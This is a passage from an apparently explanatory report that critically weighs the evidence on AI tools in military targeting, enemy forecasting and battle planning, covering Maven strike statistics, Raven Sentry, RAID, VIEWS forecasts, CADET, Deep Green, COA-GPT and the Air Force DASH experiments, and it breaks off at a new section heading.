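The timing also suggests that something other than Maven started the increase. Amnesty International counted 14 American air strikes in Somalia in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) gives 63 for 2019. The number of strikes therefore rose by 150% in the year before Maven could have had much effect, and by about a third in each of the next two years. (These totals are lower than Airwars' because Airwars includes alleged strikes that the military hasn't confirmed.)

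It isn't clear how much of the "after" period involved the software, because nobody has published how long the special operators in Somalia kept it disconnected. Poor intelligence on the ground is another possible cause. A senior Somali security official told The Nation, in *Death From Above*, that there was "not enough intelligence to justify kinetic strikes".

The casualty data are better than these doubts might suggest. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars rates a claim as "fair" when it has at least two credible sources and there was likely or confirmed military action nearby. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at between 91 and 167, while the US military has confirmed five. An analysis on Hiiraan Online objects that Airwars includes too much and may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States, but its examples come from 2023. A constant bias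 would largely cancel out when the two periods are compared, but one that grew as the battlefield became more crowded would distort the comparison.

Shabibi acknowledges the other changes, and writes that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role across enough cases. The analysis shows that harm rose after Maven arrived, which refutes any claim that civilian deaths in Somalia fell afterward. It doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, or rule out that Maven made individual strikes safer while looser rules made them more dangerous.

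A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. Failing that, researchers could look for a country where the United States loosened its rules at the same time but had not yet introduced the software. Both tests need a record of which strikes used AI, but the number of Maven-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria is still classified, according to the version of *Maven's dawn* on Airwars' site (Shabibi, 2026).

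### Does AI targeting reduce civilian harm?

Defenders of AI targeting argue, plausibly, that software might prevent civilian deaths that happen because a tired analyst misses someone or a pilot confuses two locations. For example, Maven spotted the shepherd in less than a second when the team ran it on old video. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict says AI could help militaries improve their record on civilian casualties, though she wants humans to remain accountable.

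*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) provides the most systematic support. It sorts thousands of past incidents, from countries including Afghanistan, Iraq and Somalia, by what went wrong. In one case, a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong place and hit civilians and friendly troops. The review identifies mistakes that software might catch, which helps in deciding what to build, but it didn't measure whether any fielded system catches them.

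Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The company's reply, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, included no figures that could be used to check this claim.

The 2019 strike near Barisha, Syria, shows how better detection can lead to more harm. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi identifies the occupants as three farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

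The detector correctly identified a vehicle, but detecting a vehicle doesn't establish whether the men inside are a threat. If the software had also missed the vehicle, the men might have driven home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review, so it isn't known what other information the commander had.

After American strikes in February 2024, Centcom's chief technology officer said that the command had been using computer vision to identify possible threats. The military later accepted that civilians had probably died and sent condolences to the family of Abdul Rahman Khaled Al-Rawi, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Airwars cites reports that up to five medical workers from an Iraqi militia force also died. The military hasn't said whether a model nominated the place where Al-Rawi died as a target.

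Much of the dispute comes from failing to separate civilian deaths per strike from total civilian deaths. The total equals the number of strikes multiplied by the average deaths per strike. If software halved the deaths per strike but helped a force carry out three times as many strikes, total deaths would rise by half. Its makers would be right that each strike had become safer, even though its critics would also be right that more civilians were dying.

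Which effect is larger depends heavily on officers' orders. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations between 2007 and May 2025 that linked the civilian toll to American rules on who can authorise a strike and how much civilian harm a commander may accept. A force could use faster analysis to check each target more thoroughly, or to attack more targets with the same staff. The published figures for Maven overwhelmingly describe the second use.

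### Why a long list proves little

The easiest way to get more nominations is to lower the cut-off. In the invented example, the longest list has ten times as many names as the shortest, but more than half the names on the longest list are wrong. Someone who judged the model by how many names it produced would choose the worst setting.

Duplicates inflate the count too. If two databases list the same depot under different numbers and the software fails to match the entries, the depot counts as two nominations. A headquarters that gets credit for each target it produces has little reason to look for duplicates.

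An accurate target list can also have little military value. A list of 500 correctly identified empty barracks probably won't stop an enemy division, but a list of the two bridges that carry its fuel may. Targeting software tends to pick out whatever is easy to see. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because of camouflage. A count of nominations leaves out the targets that remain hidden, which may include the most important weapons.

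Counting targets struck doesn't solve this, because some of them may be decoys. If the damage report records a decoy as "launcher destroyed", the next target list will leave out a real launcher that can still fire.

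## Predicting what the enemy will do

Predicting what a launcher's crew will do is a different problem from finding the launcher. If a damage report wrongly lists a launcher as destroyed, its crew might fire it tonight, move it, or leave it under its net. A detector's label is already right or wrong when it appears, and a patrol could check it, but nobody can check a prediction until the event happens or the deadline passes. By then the commander has usually had to act.

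### Building a forecast from past events

Engineers start by turning history into a table. Suppose a force holds 50 outposts and wants to know which ones the enemy will attack next week. Each row covers one outpost in one past week. The columns record warning signs, such as an attack the week before or shops closing early, and the last column records whether an attack followed. Training gives each sign the weight that best fits the last column. In one common method, the software adds the weights of the signs that are present to a starting value and converts the total into a probability:

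probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−total))

With a starting value of −3, an outpost with no warning signs has about a 5% chance of attack. If a recent attack adds 1.5, the chance rises to 18%, and if shops closing early adds another 1.5, it rises to 50%. The weights only describe what has tended to come before attacks, so the estimate also rises when shops close early for a holiday, unless the table has a column for holidays.

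Engineers also have to define the event they want to predict. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) defines it as deaths over the next 14 days being more than 30% above a two-week baseline. Models received 60 days of evidence about a conflict and had to predict whether this would happen. The paper classes only 29 of the 310 main test cases as easy to catch. Another 116 had a misleading lull shortly before the 14-day forecast period. A lull can mean that an enemy is exhausted or preparing an offensive, and the casualty figures may look the same in both cases.

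### How this differs from forecasting the weather

Predictions of enemy attacks are harder to test than weather forecasts. A weather service that forecasts rain for 1,000 towns every day can score 365,000 forecasts a year, while a division might face a dozen large attacks in that time. Weather forecasters can also rely on physics, but no physical law connects a commander's fuel stocks to his decision to attack.

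Probasco and colleagues add that people's intentions are observable only through their words and actions, and that data about one group may not apply to another. They advise extra scrutiny of predictions that don't rest on well-understood physics and directly applicable data. By that standard, a forecast of when a crew will launch a ballistic missile needs more scrutiny than a forecast of where the missile will land.

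A prediction about an enemy, unlike a rain forecast, can change the outcome it predicts. If a warning leads a commander to reinforce an outpost, the enemy may see the extra troops and call off the attack. The warning is then recorded as a false alarm, although it may have saved the outpost.

### Raven Sentry

American intelligence staff in Afghanistan developed a model called Raven Sentry in 2019 and 2020, when they were losing human sources because of troop withdrawals. Thomas Spahr described the project in the US Army War College journal *Parameters* in 2024. The model used unclassified data, including records of past attacks, weather, calendar events, news and social media, and commercial satellite images. It flagged places as being at higher risk of insurgent attack, and analysts could then examine those places more closely using other intelligence.

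Spahr puts the system's accuracy at about 70% by October 2020. That figure appears to be the share of the system's strongest warnings that were followed by an attack. If so, it measures precision and doesn't show how many attacks came without a warning.

The value of a 70% success rate also depends on how often attacks happened anyway and how long each warning lasted. If insurgents have an 8% chance of attacking a certain town on any day, the chance of at least one attack in two weeks is 1 − 0.92¹⁴, or about 69%. Someone who issued a two-week warning for every such town without looking at any data would be right almost as often as Raven Sentry. If each warning covered a single night, 70% would be a remarkable result.

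The project ended because the coalition left Afghanistan in August 2021, not because the model had failed. Its record is therefore too short to show whether the model would have stayed accurate as the insurgents changed their habits.

### RAID

In 2004, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) programme to try to predict individual movements in a street battle. Kott and Ownby (2005), in *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations*, explained that existing planning software filled in the details of a plan without accounting for the possibility that the enemy might anticipate and counter it.

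RAID searched through moves and countermoves, somewhat like a chess program, and used rules of thumb to skip most of the possibilities. A second part of the software inferred the mood and goals of each enemy team from its behaviour, and a third looked for deception.

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005. Five experienced wargamers controlled 20 insurgent teams in a simulated city, against a commander with 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles. The commander fought each scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID, which predicted enemy movements up to 30 minutes ahead, and once with a staff of four experts.

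RAID was clearly better at predicting movement, since the staff's average error in distance was twice as large. Its effect on the outcome of the battles is much less certain. The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs of games, but if RAID and the staff were equally good, RAID would win at least 11 pairs about 24% of the time by chance. In the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance of that difference at 81%, below the 95% researchers usually require. Matching the staff would still have been useful, because RAID did the work of four people, but 18 pairs of games are too few to show that the two were equal.

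The conditions also made prediction easier, because both sides knew the exact position, strength and movement of every unit. The insurgents still attempted nine feints. RAID identified four of them and the staff identified three. Commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the scores reflect its suggested plans as well as its predictions.

In one game, RAID labelled a team on the commander's flank "cowardly". He did not reinforce the flank, and the team never attacked. However, the organisers had told some insurgent teams to act out assigned emotions. A real enemy could act timid to get a commander to leave a flank open.

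In later experiments described in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016), each side began with information on only about 20% to 25% of the opposing force. RAID's estimates of enemy positions were within 50 metres 34% of the time, compared with 10% for the staff. This is good evidence that software can help locate hidden fighters at a given moment, but it doesn't show whether software can predict where they will go next.

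The measure of error was also generous. Testers drew a circle around each estimated position, widened the circles until they contained half of the real positions, and recorded the radius as the error. An ambush team far from every estimated position might therefore not affect the score. Kott and Milks acknowledge that requiring 60% of the positions instead of half could significantly change the conclusions.

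The games took place in comfortable conference rooms, so the staff may have performed better than they would in combat, where fear and exhaustion affect people but not software. The US Army later tried RAID with real soldiers and vehicles, but Kott and Milks give no scores from that trial. Kott worked at DARPA during the programme, so these accounts aren't independent evaluations.

### Conflict forecasts against a simple rule

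Researchers who forecast deaths in armed conflict have done more to test their predictions publicly. Their best-known system, VIEWS, predicts deaths by country and by squares of land about 55 kilometres across. According to ReliefWeb, a UN humanitarian information service, it identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. But wars often last for years, so copying the previous year's list of deadliest countries might have worked about as well.

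VIEWS ran a prediction challenge that made that kind of comparison (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*). Thirteen teams submitted forecasts by the end of June 2024 for each of the following 12 months, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the results.

The teams had to give a probability for each possible number of deaths. An average can hide the risk of a massacre. For example, a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths. The main score extends the Brier score to forecasts of numbers. For every number *x*, it takes the forecast chance of at most *x* deaths, subtracts 1 if there were at most *x* deaths or 0 if there were more, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, so lower is better. Hegre and colleagues give this example.

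| Forecast | Score if nobody dies | Score if 101 people die | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of no deaths, 10% chance of 101 | 1.01 | 81.81 | 41.41 |
| 50% chance of no deaths, 50% chance of 120 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The second forecast has the better average here because half the cases are violent. In the real data, 87% of monthly country figures are zero. If 101 people died in each of the other 13%, the first forecast would average about 11.5, much better than the second. A forecaster can therefore score well overall by predicting peace nearly everywhere, yet do badly in the months when people most need a warning.

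The simple rule in the challenge, called Conflictology, treats each of the past 12 months' death tolls as equally likely to occur again. If a country had nine months with no deaths and three with 40 each, the rule gives a 75% chance of no deaths and a 25% chance of 40. In February 2025, about eight months into the forecast period, it was leading the rankings for both countries and squares, according to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the challenge.

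*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes a later, more sophisticated model that combines many decision trees, and reports that VIEWS ranked it first among all contributions for the squares. It may not have beaten Conflictology, which was the organisers' benchmark and not a contribution. The model did beat the benchmarks in almost every test on data from 2018 to 2023, but its developers could already have known the outcomes.

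*From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) also notes that most models in leading competitions fail to outperform the simple rule. When the researchers tried forecasting from news text, Mistral, a large language model, did substantially worse than their similar baseline. They called Mistral "essentially useless" for forecasting, although much smaller language models did better.

In *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) claim that their model substantially improves on VIEWS's own. But their summary doesn't list Conflictology among the rivals, and they published after the test period had ended. Their analysis also helps explain why a simple rule works so well. Over short periods, most of the accuracy came from recent violence continuing or spreading to neighbouring areas, and slow-changing conditions added little.

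A rule that copies the past year can't predict a war in a peaceful country. Hegre and colleagues report that even very sophisticated models in an earlier competition tended to miss such outbreaks, and that a forecast of "no change" beat most of them. Accuracy also varies from year to year. In the results published with *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Conflictology's average error was about nine times as large in 2022 as in 2019.

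### Can more data remove the uncertainty?

Some officials and companies hope for far more than this. The Russian statement about "eliminating uncertainty" also included a prediction that AI would completely remove the human factor from military decisions. The American contractor Leidos advertises a system that forecasts instability up to five years ahead.

Probasco and colleagues compare predicting where an enemy will move to predicting what an opponent will play in rock, paper, scissors. If the opponent chooses at random, a record of a million earlier rounds won't improve the forecast, just as past coin tosses don't help predict the next one.

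An uncertain forecast can still be useful. Suppose a commander has one reserve unit and two roads to defend, and without a forecast would choose the right road half the time. If calibrated forecasts give one road a 60% chance of being attacked each night, following them would put the reserve in the right place on about 60 nights out of 100 instead of 50. Enemy commanders' choices aren't completely random, because they need bridges and fuel and have habits. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* makes a similar case about wars as a whole, which tend to recur and to cluster in the same regions.

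How much the 60% helps depends on whether the enemy has accounted for the defender's response. The table shows a hypothetical enemy's chance of breaking through.

| | Reserve on north road | Reserve on south road |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacks north | 40% | 80% |
| Enemy attacks south | 70% | 10% |

If the enemy picks the north road at random 60% of the time, his overall chance of success is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 70% = 52% with the reserve in the north, and 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52% with it in the south. The 60% forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the commander decide where to put the reserve. If the enemy goes north 80% of the time out of habit, his chance is 46% with the reserve in the north and 66% with it in the south, so the forecast helps a great deal. That advantage will shrink if he notices that the reserve is always in the north.

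The counter-argument is convincing for enemies with habits or few options, but it also requires evidence that events forecast at 60% happen about 60% of the time. After 25 forecasts, the typical error in the measured success rate is about 10 percentage points, so a staff could hardly tell a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from a coin toss. Reducing the error to one point would take 2,400 forecasts, and the enemy's behaviour would have to stay the same throughout.

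A review by Minguela-Castro and colleagues found that few combat models have adequate validation, apart from those based on physics. Probasco and colleagues note that commanders still receive models that aren't based on physics, to help them think through a campaign. These models are harder to validate because nobody can repeat a battle, whereas gunners can test a model of a shell's flight by firing another shell. Kott and Milks looked for real battles on which to test RAID and found very few with good enough records of where the enemy had been.

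## Generating and comparing battle plans

Planning software uses estimates of the enemy to generate courses of action for friendly forces. It can now produce hundreds in the time a staff needs to write one, so the main difficulty is judging which are good.

### From a goal to a ranked list

A planner first gives the software a goal, a list of forces and a set of limits. The goal might be to get a brigade across a river by dawn. The list of forces includes each unit's position, speed, fuel and weapons, and the enemy's estimated positions. The limits might include a bridge that can't carry tanks and a ban on firing near a hospital.

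The software then generates candidate plans. It can't try every possible plan, because there are more than four billion ways (4¹⁶) to assign 16 units to four bridges, even ignoring timing. A search program builds plans one choice at a time and abandons unpromising plans early. An optimisation program starts with a complete plan, changes part of it, and keeps the change if the score improves. It can get stuck on a plan that no small change improves, even if a very different plan would be better. A large language model writes a plan in seconds from a description of the problem, but the plan may break one of the limits, so other software or a person has to check it.

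Finally, a simulator plays out each plan, a formula turns the result into a score, and the software ranks the plans by score.

Suppose a brigade can cross a river at a bridge or at a ford further away, and an enemy reserve may be hiding near the bridge. Each plan's score is the percentage of vehicles across by dawn minus twice the percentage lost.

| Plan | Across by dawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
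| Bridge, reserve elsewhere | 90% | 5% | 80 |
| Bridge, reserve nearby | 50% | 30% | −10 |
| Ford, wherever the reserve is | 60% | 5% | 50 |

If the chance that the reserve is near the bridge is *p*, the bridge plan's expected score is 80 − 90*p*. The bridge plan ranks first when *p* is 20%, with a score of 62, but falls behind the ford plan when *p* is 40%, with a score of 44. The ranking changes when *p* is one in three, and few intelligence staffs could reliably tell a 20% chance from a 40% one.

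The ranking also depends on how much the commander minds losses. If the formula subtracted the percentage lost only once, the bridge would again score higher at 40%, by 59 to 55. A screen that showed only "bridge 62, ford 50" would hide all of this. Software could instead display the one-in-three figure, so the staff could see that finding the reserve matters more than refining either plan.

### CADET and Deep Green

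Armies were experimenting with battle-planning software long before language models. Development of CADET, the Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool, began in 1996 with US Army funding. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) describes how it worked. An officer supplied the basic idea of an attack as a sketch and a short statement. CADET used hand-written rules to break each task into smaller ones. It assigned these to units, scheduled them, and recalculated routes, supplies and losses as it went.

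The software also added likely enemy reactions and ways to counter them. For example, if a friendly battery was due to fire, enemy guns would probably fire back, so the plan had to allow for moving the battery. A finished plan could contain hundreds of tasks and took about 20 seconds to generate on a laptop.

CADET's developers tested it on five brigade attacks from Army exercises for which human staffs had written detailed plans. CADET produced its own plans from the same sketches the staffs had used, and a retired officer changed or deleted no more than 2–3% of the entries. Nine serving officers then graded plans from both sources without knowing whether a computer had helped with any of them. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10, and the staffs' plans averaged 4.4. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, compared with an estimated 16 for a staff plan.

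The saving in labour is convincing, because a 40-fold difference would still be large even if the estimate were far off. It is less certain that the plans were equally good. Each judge graded four packages, giving 36 grades in total. If half of those were for CADET's packages, the typical error in the difference between the averages would be about 0.7 points, so either side could have been a full point better. Neither side reached half marks. The test also measured only how well CADET filled in the details, since people had already chosen the basic plan.

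The judges graded the plans on paper, and none of the plans was carried out. CADET's loss estimates may have helped its grades. The developers started with a published formula for battle casualties, but its results didn't match what users expected, so they adjusted it until it agreed with panels of officers. Other officers would then tend to find the estimates plausible, whether or not they would match losses in real battles.

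Ground and colleagues also report that users had trouble understanding the computer's table of tasks, although its format was conventional. They suspect that such a table is good for recording one's own thinking but poor at explaining someone else's. An officer who has spent four hours writing a plan knows why each entry is there, while an officer who receives one from the computer in 20 seconds has to work out the reasons afterwards.

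DARPA's next attempt, Deep Green, gave commanders a larger role in creating the options. DARPA acknowledged in its request for proposals that "leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action," according to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid*. Commanders would draw and describe their own options, so the computer would at first only produce variations on them.

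Deep Green had three main parts. Commander's Associate would turn a sketch and spoken instructions into a plan. Blitzkrieg, a fast simulator, would generate many possible outcomes. During the battle, Crystal Ball would use incoming reports to update the probability of each outcome. It would drop the unlikely ones and prompt the commander for more options where trouble was becoming likely. USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008), a university account of the programme, describes the aim as having options ready before the commander needed them.

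The software has to drop unlikely outcomes because the number of possibilities grows so fast. If each side has three choices at every stage, there are nine combinations per stage and 9⁵, or 59,049, possible battles after five stages. But an enemy could exploit the omissions with a convincing feint that makes its real attack look unlikely, so that the software drops it.

DARPA awarded Deep Green contracts of $5.2 million to BAE Systems and $6.6 million to SAIC, and planned two tests in each phase. Defense Industry Daily thought exploring "what-ifs" in advance had real promise, but doubted whether DARPA could solve all the problems it had set itself. Its account describes what DARPA wanted to build but gives no test results, so it can't show how well Deep Green worked.

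### COA-GPT

Language models removed much of the work of writing rules. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo short extracts from military doctrine, a mission, a description of the terrain, and the type and exact position of every unit on both sides. Within seconds, the model returned several plans, each with an explanation and one command for every friendly unit. A commander could then ask for changes in ordinary language.

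The two researchers, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, tested the plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit that was destroyed or retreated across a bridge.

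COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier AI methods, even with only text input and no human feedback. One of those earlier methods had needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. Human feedback improved COA-GPT's plans further. Its best version came within 3.4% of the average score of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

These results show that a general-purpose language model can write a workable plan for a simple battle without special training. They are weaker evidence that it plans nearly as well as an expert, because the 50 runs of each version covered only five plans, with ten runs each. The game is mostly deterministic, so repeated runs of one plan add little information, and the effective sample size is closer to five than to 50.

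Some of the improvement came from the researchers' own tactical idea, which they gave the model as feedback. They gave the same instructions each time. In the second round, they told the model to send only the scout to one bridge and to split most of the other units into two groups that would advance on the enemy's artillery.

COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start, whereas the other players could adjust throughout the battle. If so, the losses partly reflect how the researchers used the model. But any real force that stuck to its first plan as rigidly would have the same problem.

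The enemy was unusually easy to plan against because its ground units moved to fixed positions and fired at whatever came into range, its aircraft flew a fixed patrol, and the model knew where they all started. Goecks and Waytowich say that future simulations should include enemy commanders with their own intentions and strategies. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so a newer model might well do better, but a higher score against the same passive enemy would not show that it could outwit a real one.

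*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) lists language models among the newest methods for producing plans quickly. The best-known tests of AI planning tools with military staff are the US Air Force's DASH experiments.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments bring software firms and battle managers together in Las Vegas to build and test planning tools in about two weeks. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* explains that the first experiment, in April 2025, was about identifying the possible and permissible actions toward something on the battlefield, such as attacking or resupplying it. The Air Force claimed that AI sped up this work sevenfold without adding mistakes.

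The Air Force's DASH-2 experiment focused on choosing the best weapon for each target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. He added that some of the AI plans were not completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

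The official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* by Henley of Air Force public affairs, was more positive. Henley wrote that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance" and that changing one algorithm would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

Claude and the press release don't necessarily contradict each other. If staff also produced some unworkable plans, the software could be as accurate as people and still sometimes be wrong. But "on par" means little without the staff's own success rate, which isn't in the release. The 90% figure describes what a correction would have achieved, so it isn't a result from the experiment.

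The size of the speed advantage depends on how it is measured. Eight seconds is 120 times as fast as 16 minutes, but the tools were 400 times as fast per plan because they also made more plans. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind DASH, as saying the advantage was only 16-fold. He may have been averaging over more tools and problems.

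These ratios exclude the time people need to check the plans. If an officer spent two minutes on each of the ten AI plans, checking would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. Two firms' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At two minutes per solution, checking one problem's solutions would take about ten hours. Staff would have to rely on the software's ranking or on automatic checks, and an automatic check that ignored clouds would pass the infrared weapon every time.

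The problems in DASH-3, held in September 2025, were broader and included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electronic signal and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Seven developer teams and American, Canadian and British operators took part. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable" and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

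The difference of 49 percentage points is large but hard to interpret. The Air Force evaluated the plans, but the release doesn't identify the judges, define "viable", or explain whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The judges in the CADET test didn't know which plans came from software.

The release also omits the number of plans. If the best tool had produced 29 valid plans out of 30, a standard calculation would put its underlying success rate between about 83% and 99%. Even the bottom of that range is far above 48%, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference. The number of separate problems matters more than the number of plans. Fifty plans for the same airstrike may all depend on the same fuel calculation, so they provide much less evidence than one plan for each of 50 different problems.

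Choosing the best tool after the test also makes the software look better than it is. Suppose seven tools were equally good, each with an 80% chance of producing a valid plan, and each produced 30 plans. The top scorer would typically reach nearly 90% by luck alone. This effect can't explain the whole difference either, but a fair comparison would set the average tool against the average crew, or the best tool against the best crew. An air force that buys one of these products also needs to know how badly the worst one did.

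Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the organisers deliberately put the human planners under pressure and gave them problems outside their normal training. Most were used to air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified data instead of the figures they knew from their own networks.

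People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. According to Ohlund, people often forgot parts of it under pressure, while the best tools retained everything. This advantage would matter in a war where staff faced unfamiliar weapons and problems. But the 48% figure may be a poor guide to how an experienced crew does its usual job.

The firm with the 97% tool had also prepared the data beforehand by putting the spreadsheets into a consistent form and translating the written guidance. The comparison of 19 minutes with one minute leaves out this work, which somebody would have to repeat whenever the information changed. Information about an enemy is unlikely to arrive in a consistent form.

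The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. In Claude's example from DASH-2, cloud over the target made the plan a bad one. The tools may have had fewer chances to make that kind of mistake in DASH-3, so the success rate might have risen partly because the problems had changed. SIGNAL Media describes weather as a key focus, but Ohlund said it wasn't a primary one.

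Finally, the judges in DASH-3 assessed proposed solutions to hypothetical problems. None of the accounts mentions an opposing team that could react to a plan, or anyone playing the plans through to see who won. An unexpected enemy move could ruin a plan that was valid when the judges read it. The experiment also compared the tools' plans with people's plans, but in a force that adopted such software, people would work with it. It would take a separate test to show whether crews using the tools would catch the remaining 3% of bad plans, or reject some of the good ones.

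Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The result is good evidence that software can apply a large, well-organised set of rules and figures faster and more consistently than stressed people can, which is useful in planning but only part of it.

The Air Force has since tried running several tools together, in the MASH experiment in May 2026 and another DASH experiment in July. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying the MASH results showed a "significant acceleration in decision-making speed", but the analysis was still under way. For the July experiment, ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a government-owned program that lets competing firms' applications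 run in one test environment. That would make it easier to give every tool the same problems and publish all the scores.

### Why a valid plan can be a bad one

A plan is valid if a force could carry it out, which means the aircraft have enough fuel, the weapons suit the targets, and no unit has to be in two places at once. A good plan also has to be worth carrying out, given the alternatives and what might happen next. A plan that sends the last tanker aircraft to protect the drifting Navy ship could be valid but still prove disastrous if the enemy attacked an air base an hour later.

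People and software can use known facts to check most of what makes a plan valid. Judging whether the plan is good is harder because, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), military planning "rarely admits a single correct answer". Two competent commanders might choose different plans because one would accept more casualties to finish sooner.

When software ranks battle plans by score, the scoring rule fixes in advance how much each gain and loss counts, often without the commander noticing. COA-GPT's rule adds 10 points for each friendly unit that crosses the river and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracts 10 for each friendly unit lost, so destroying an enemy infantry unit offsets losing a tank. Suppose two plans get all 16 friendly units across. The first destroys all 17 enemy units but loses eight of its own, and scores 160 + 170 − 80 = 250. The second destroys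 eight and loses none, and scores 160 + 80 = 240. The software would recommend the first plan, which loses half the force. The rule gives no points for seizing the objective, although that was the purpose of the mission.

*WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, warns that scoring plans by enemy casualties or ground gained could repeat old mistakes from wars of attrition. Engineers can add terms to the score for the objective, ammunition and civilian deaths. An ally's trust, troops' exhaustion and the chance that a local truce will hold are much harder to quantify, but a formula that omits them ranks plans as if they didn't matter.

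Errors in the simulator also tend to make the top-scoring plan look better than it is, and this problem gets worse as the software generates more plans. Suppose a simulator's scores are typically 10 points too high or too low, and that every plan would really score 50. The highest of ten simulated scores would average about 65, and the highest of 300 about 79. The commander gains nothing from the extra 290 plans, which only add chances for a large error in a plan's favour. Real plans differ in quality, so the top-scoring one is often better than average, but its score will still tend to be too high.

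More plans also give little protection if they all share a false assumption. If ten plans each have an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is about six in a million. But if all ten depend on the same road, and there is a 20% chance that the enemy has mined it, that chance is at least 20%. A staff could easily mistake such plans for real alternatives because they may have different names, timings and units.

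Supporters of these tools reply that more options help a staff find such weaknesses sooner. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that could approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, jamming and surveillance. A staff with time to work out only one route might not discover until take-off that the route required a tanker and none was available. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, was sceptical at first but came to see some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a starting point.

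When CADET's developers modelled surveillance drones, they found that users planning to watch a target continuously tended to forget the time each drone needed for refuelling and maintenance. Suppose a drone can watch for four hours but then needs six to fly home, refuel and return. Continuous coverage takes at least three drones, because two would leave a gap of two hours in every ten. A program that does this calculation for every plan will catch the mistake before the drones lose the target.

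This is a strong argument for generating options early, if they differ in important ways and someone has time to examine them. A staff could ask for five plans that make different assumptions about the enemy, instead of 300 plans that share one assumption. It could then test all five under each assumption and look for one that does tolerably well every time. In the river example, the ford scores 50 wherever the reserve is, while the bridge scores either 80 or −10. A commander who can't find the reserve might reasonably choose the ford, even when the software ranks the bridge first.

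## Strategic advice from large language models

Officers can inspect a ranking formula and dispute its weights, but a large language model provides no such formula for its recommendations. It may also recommend crossing a river at the ford, then recommend the bridge when asked again.

### How a description becomes advice

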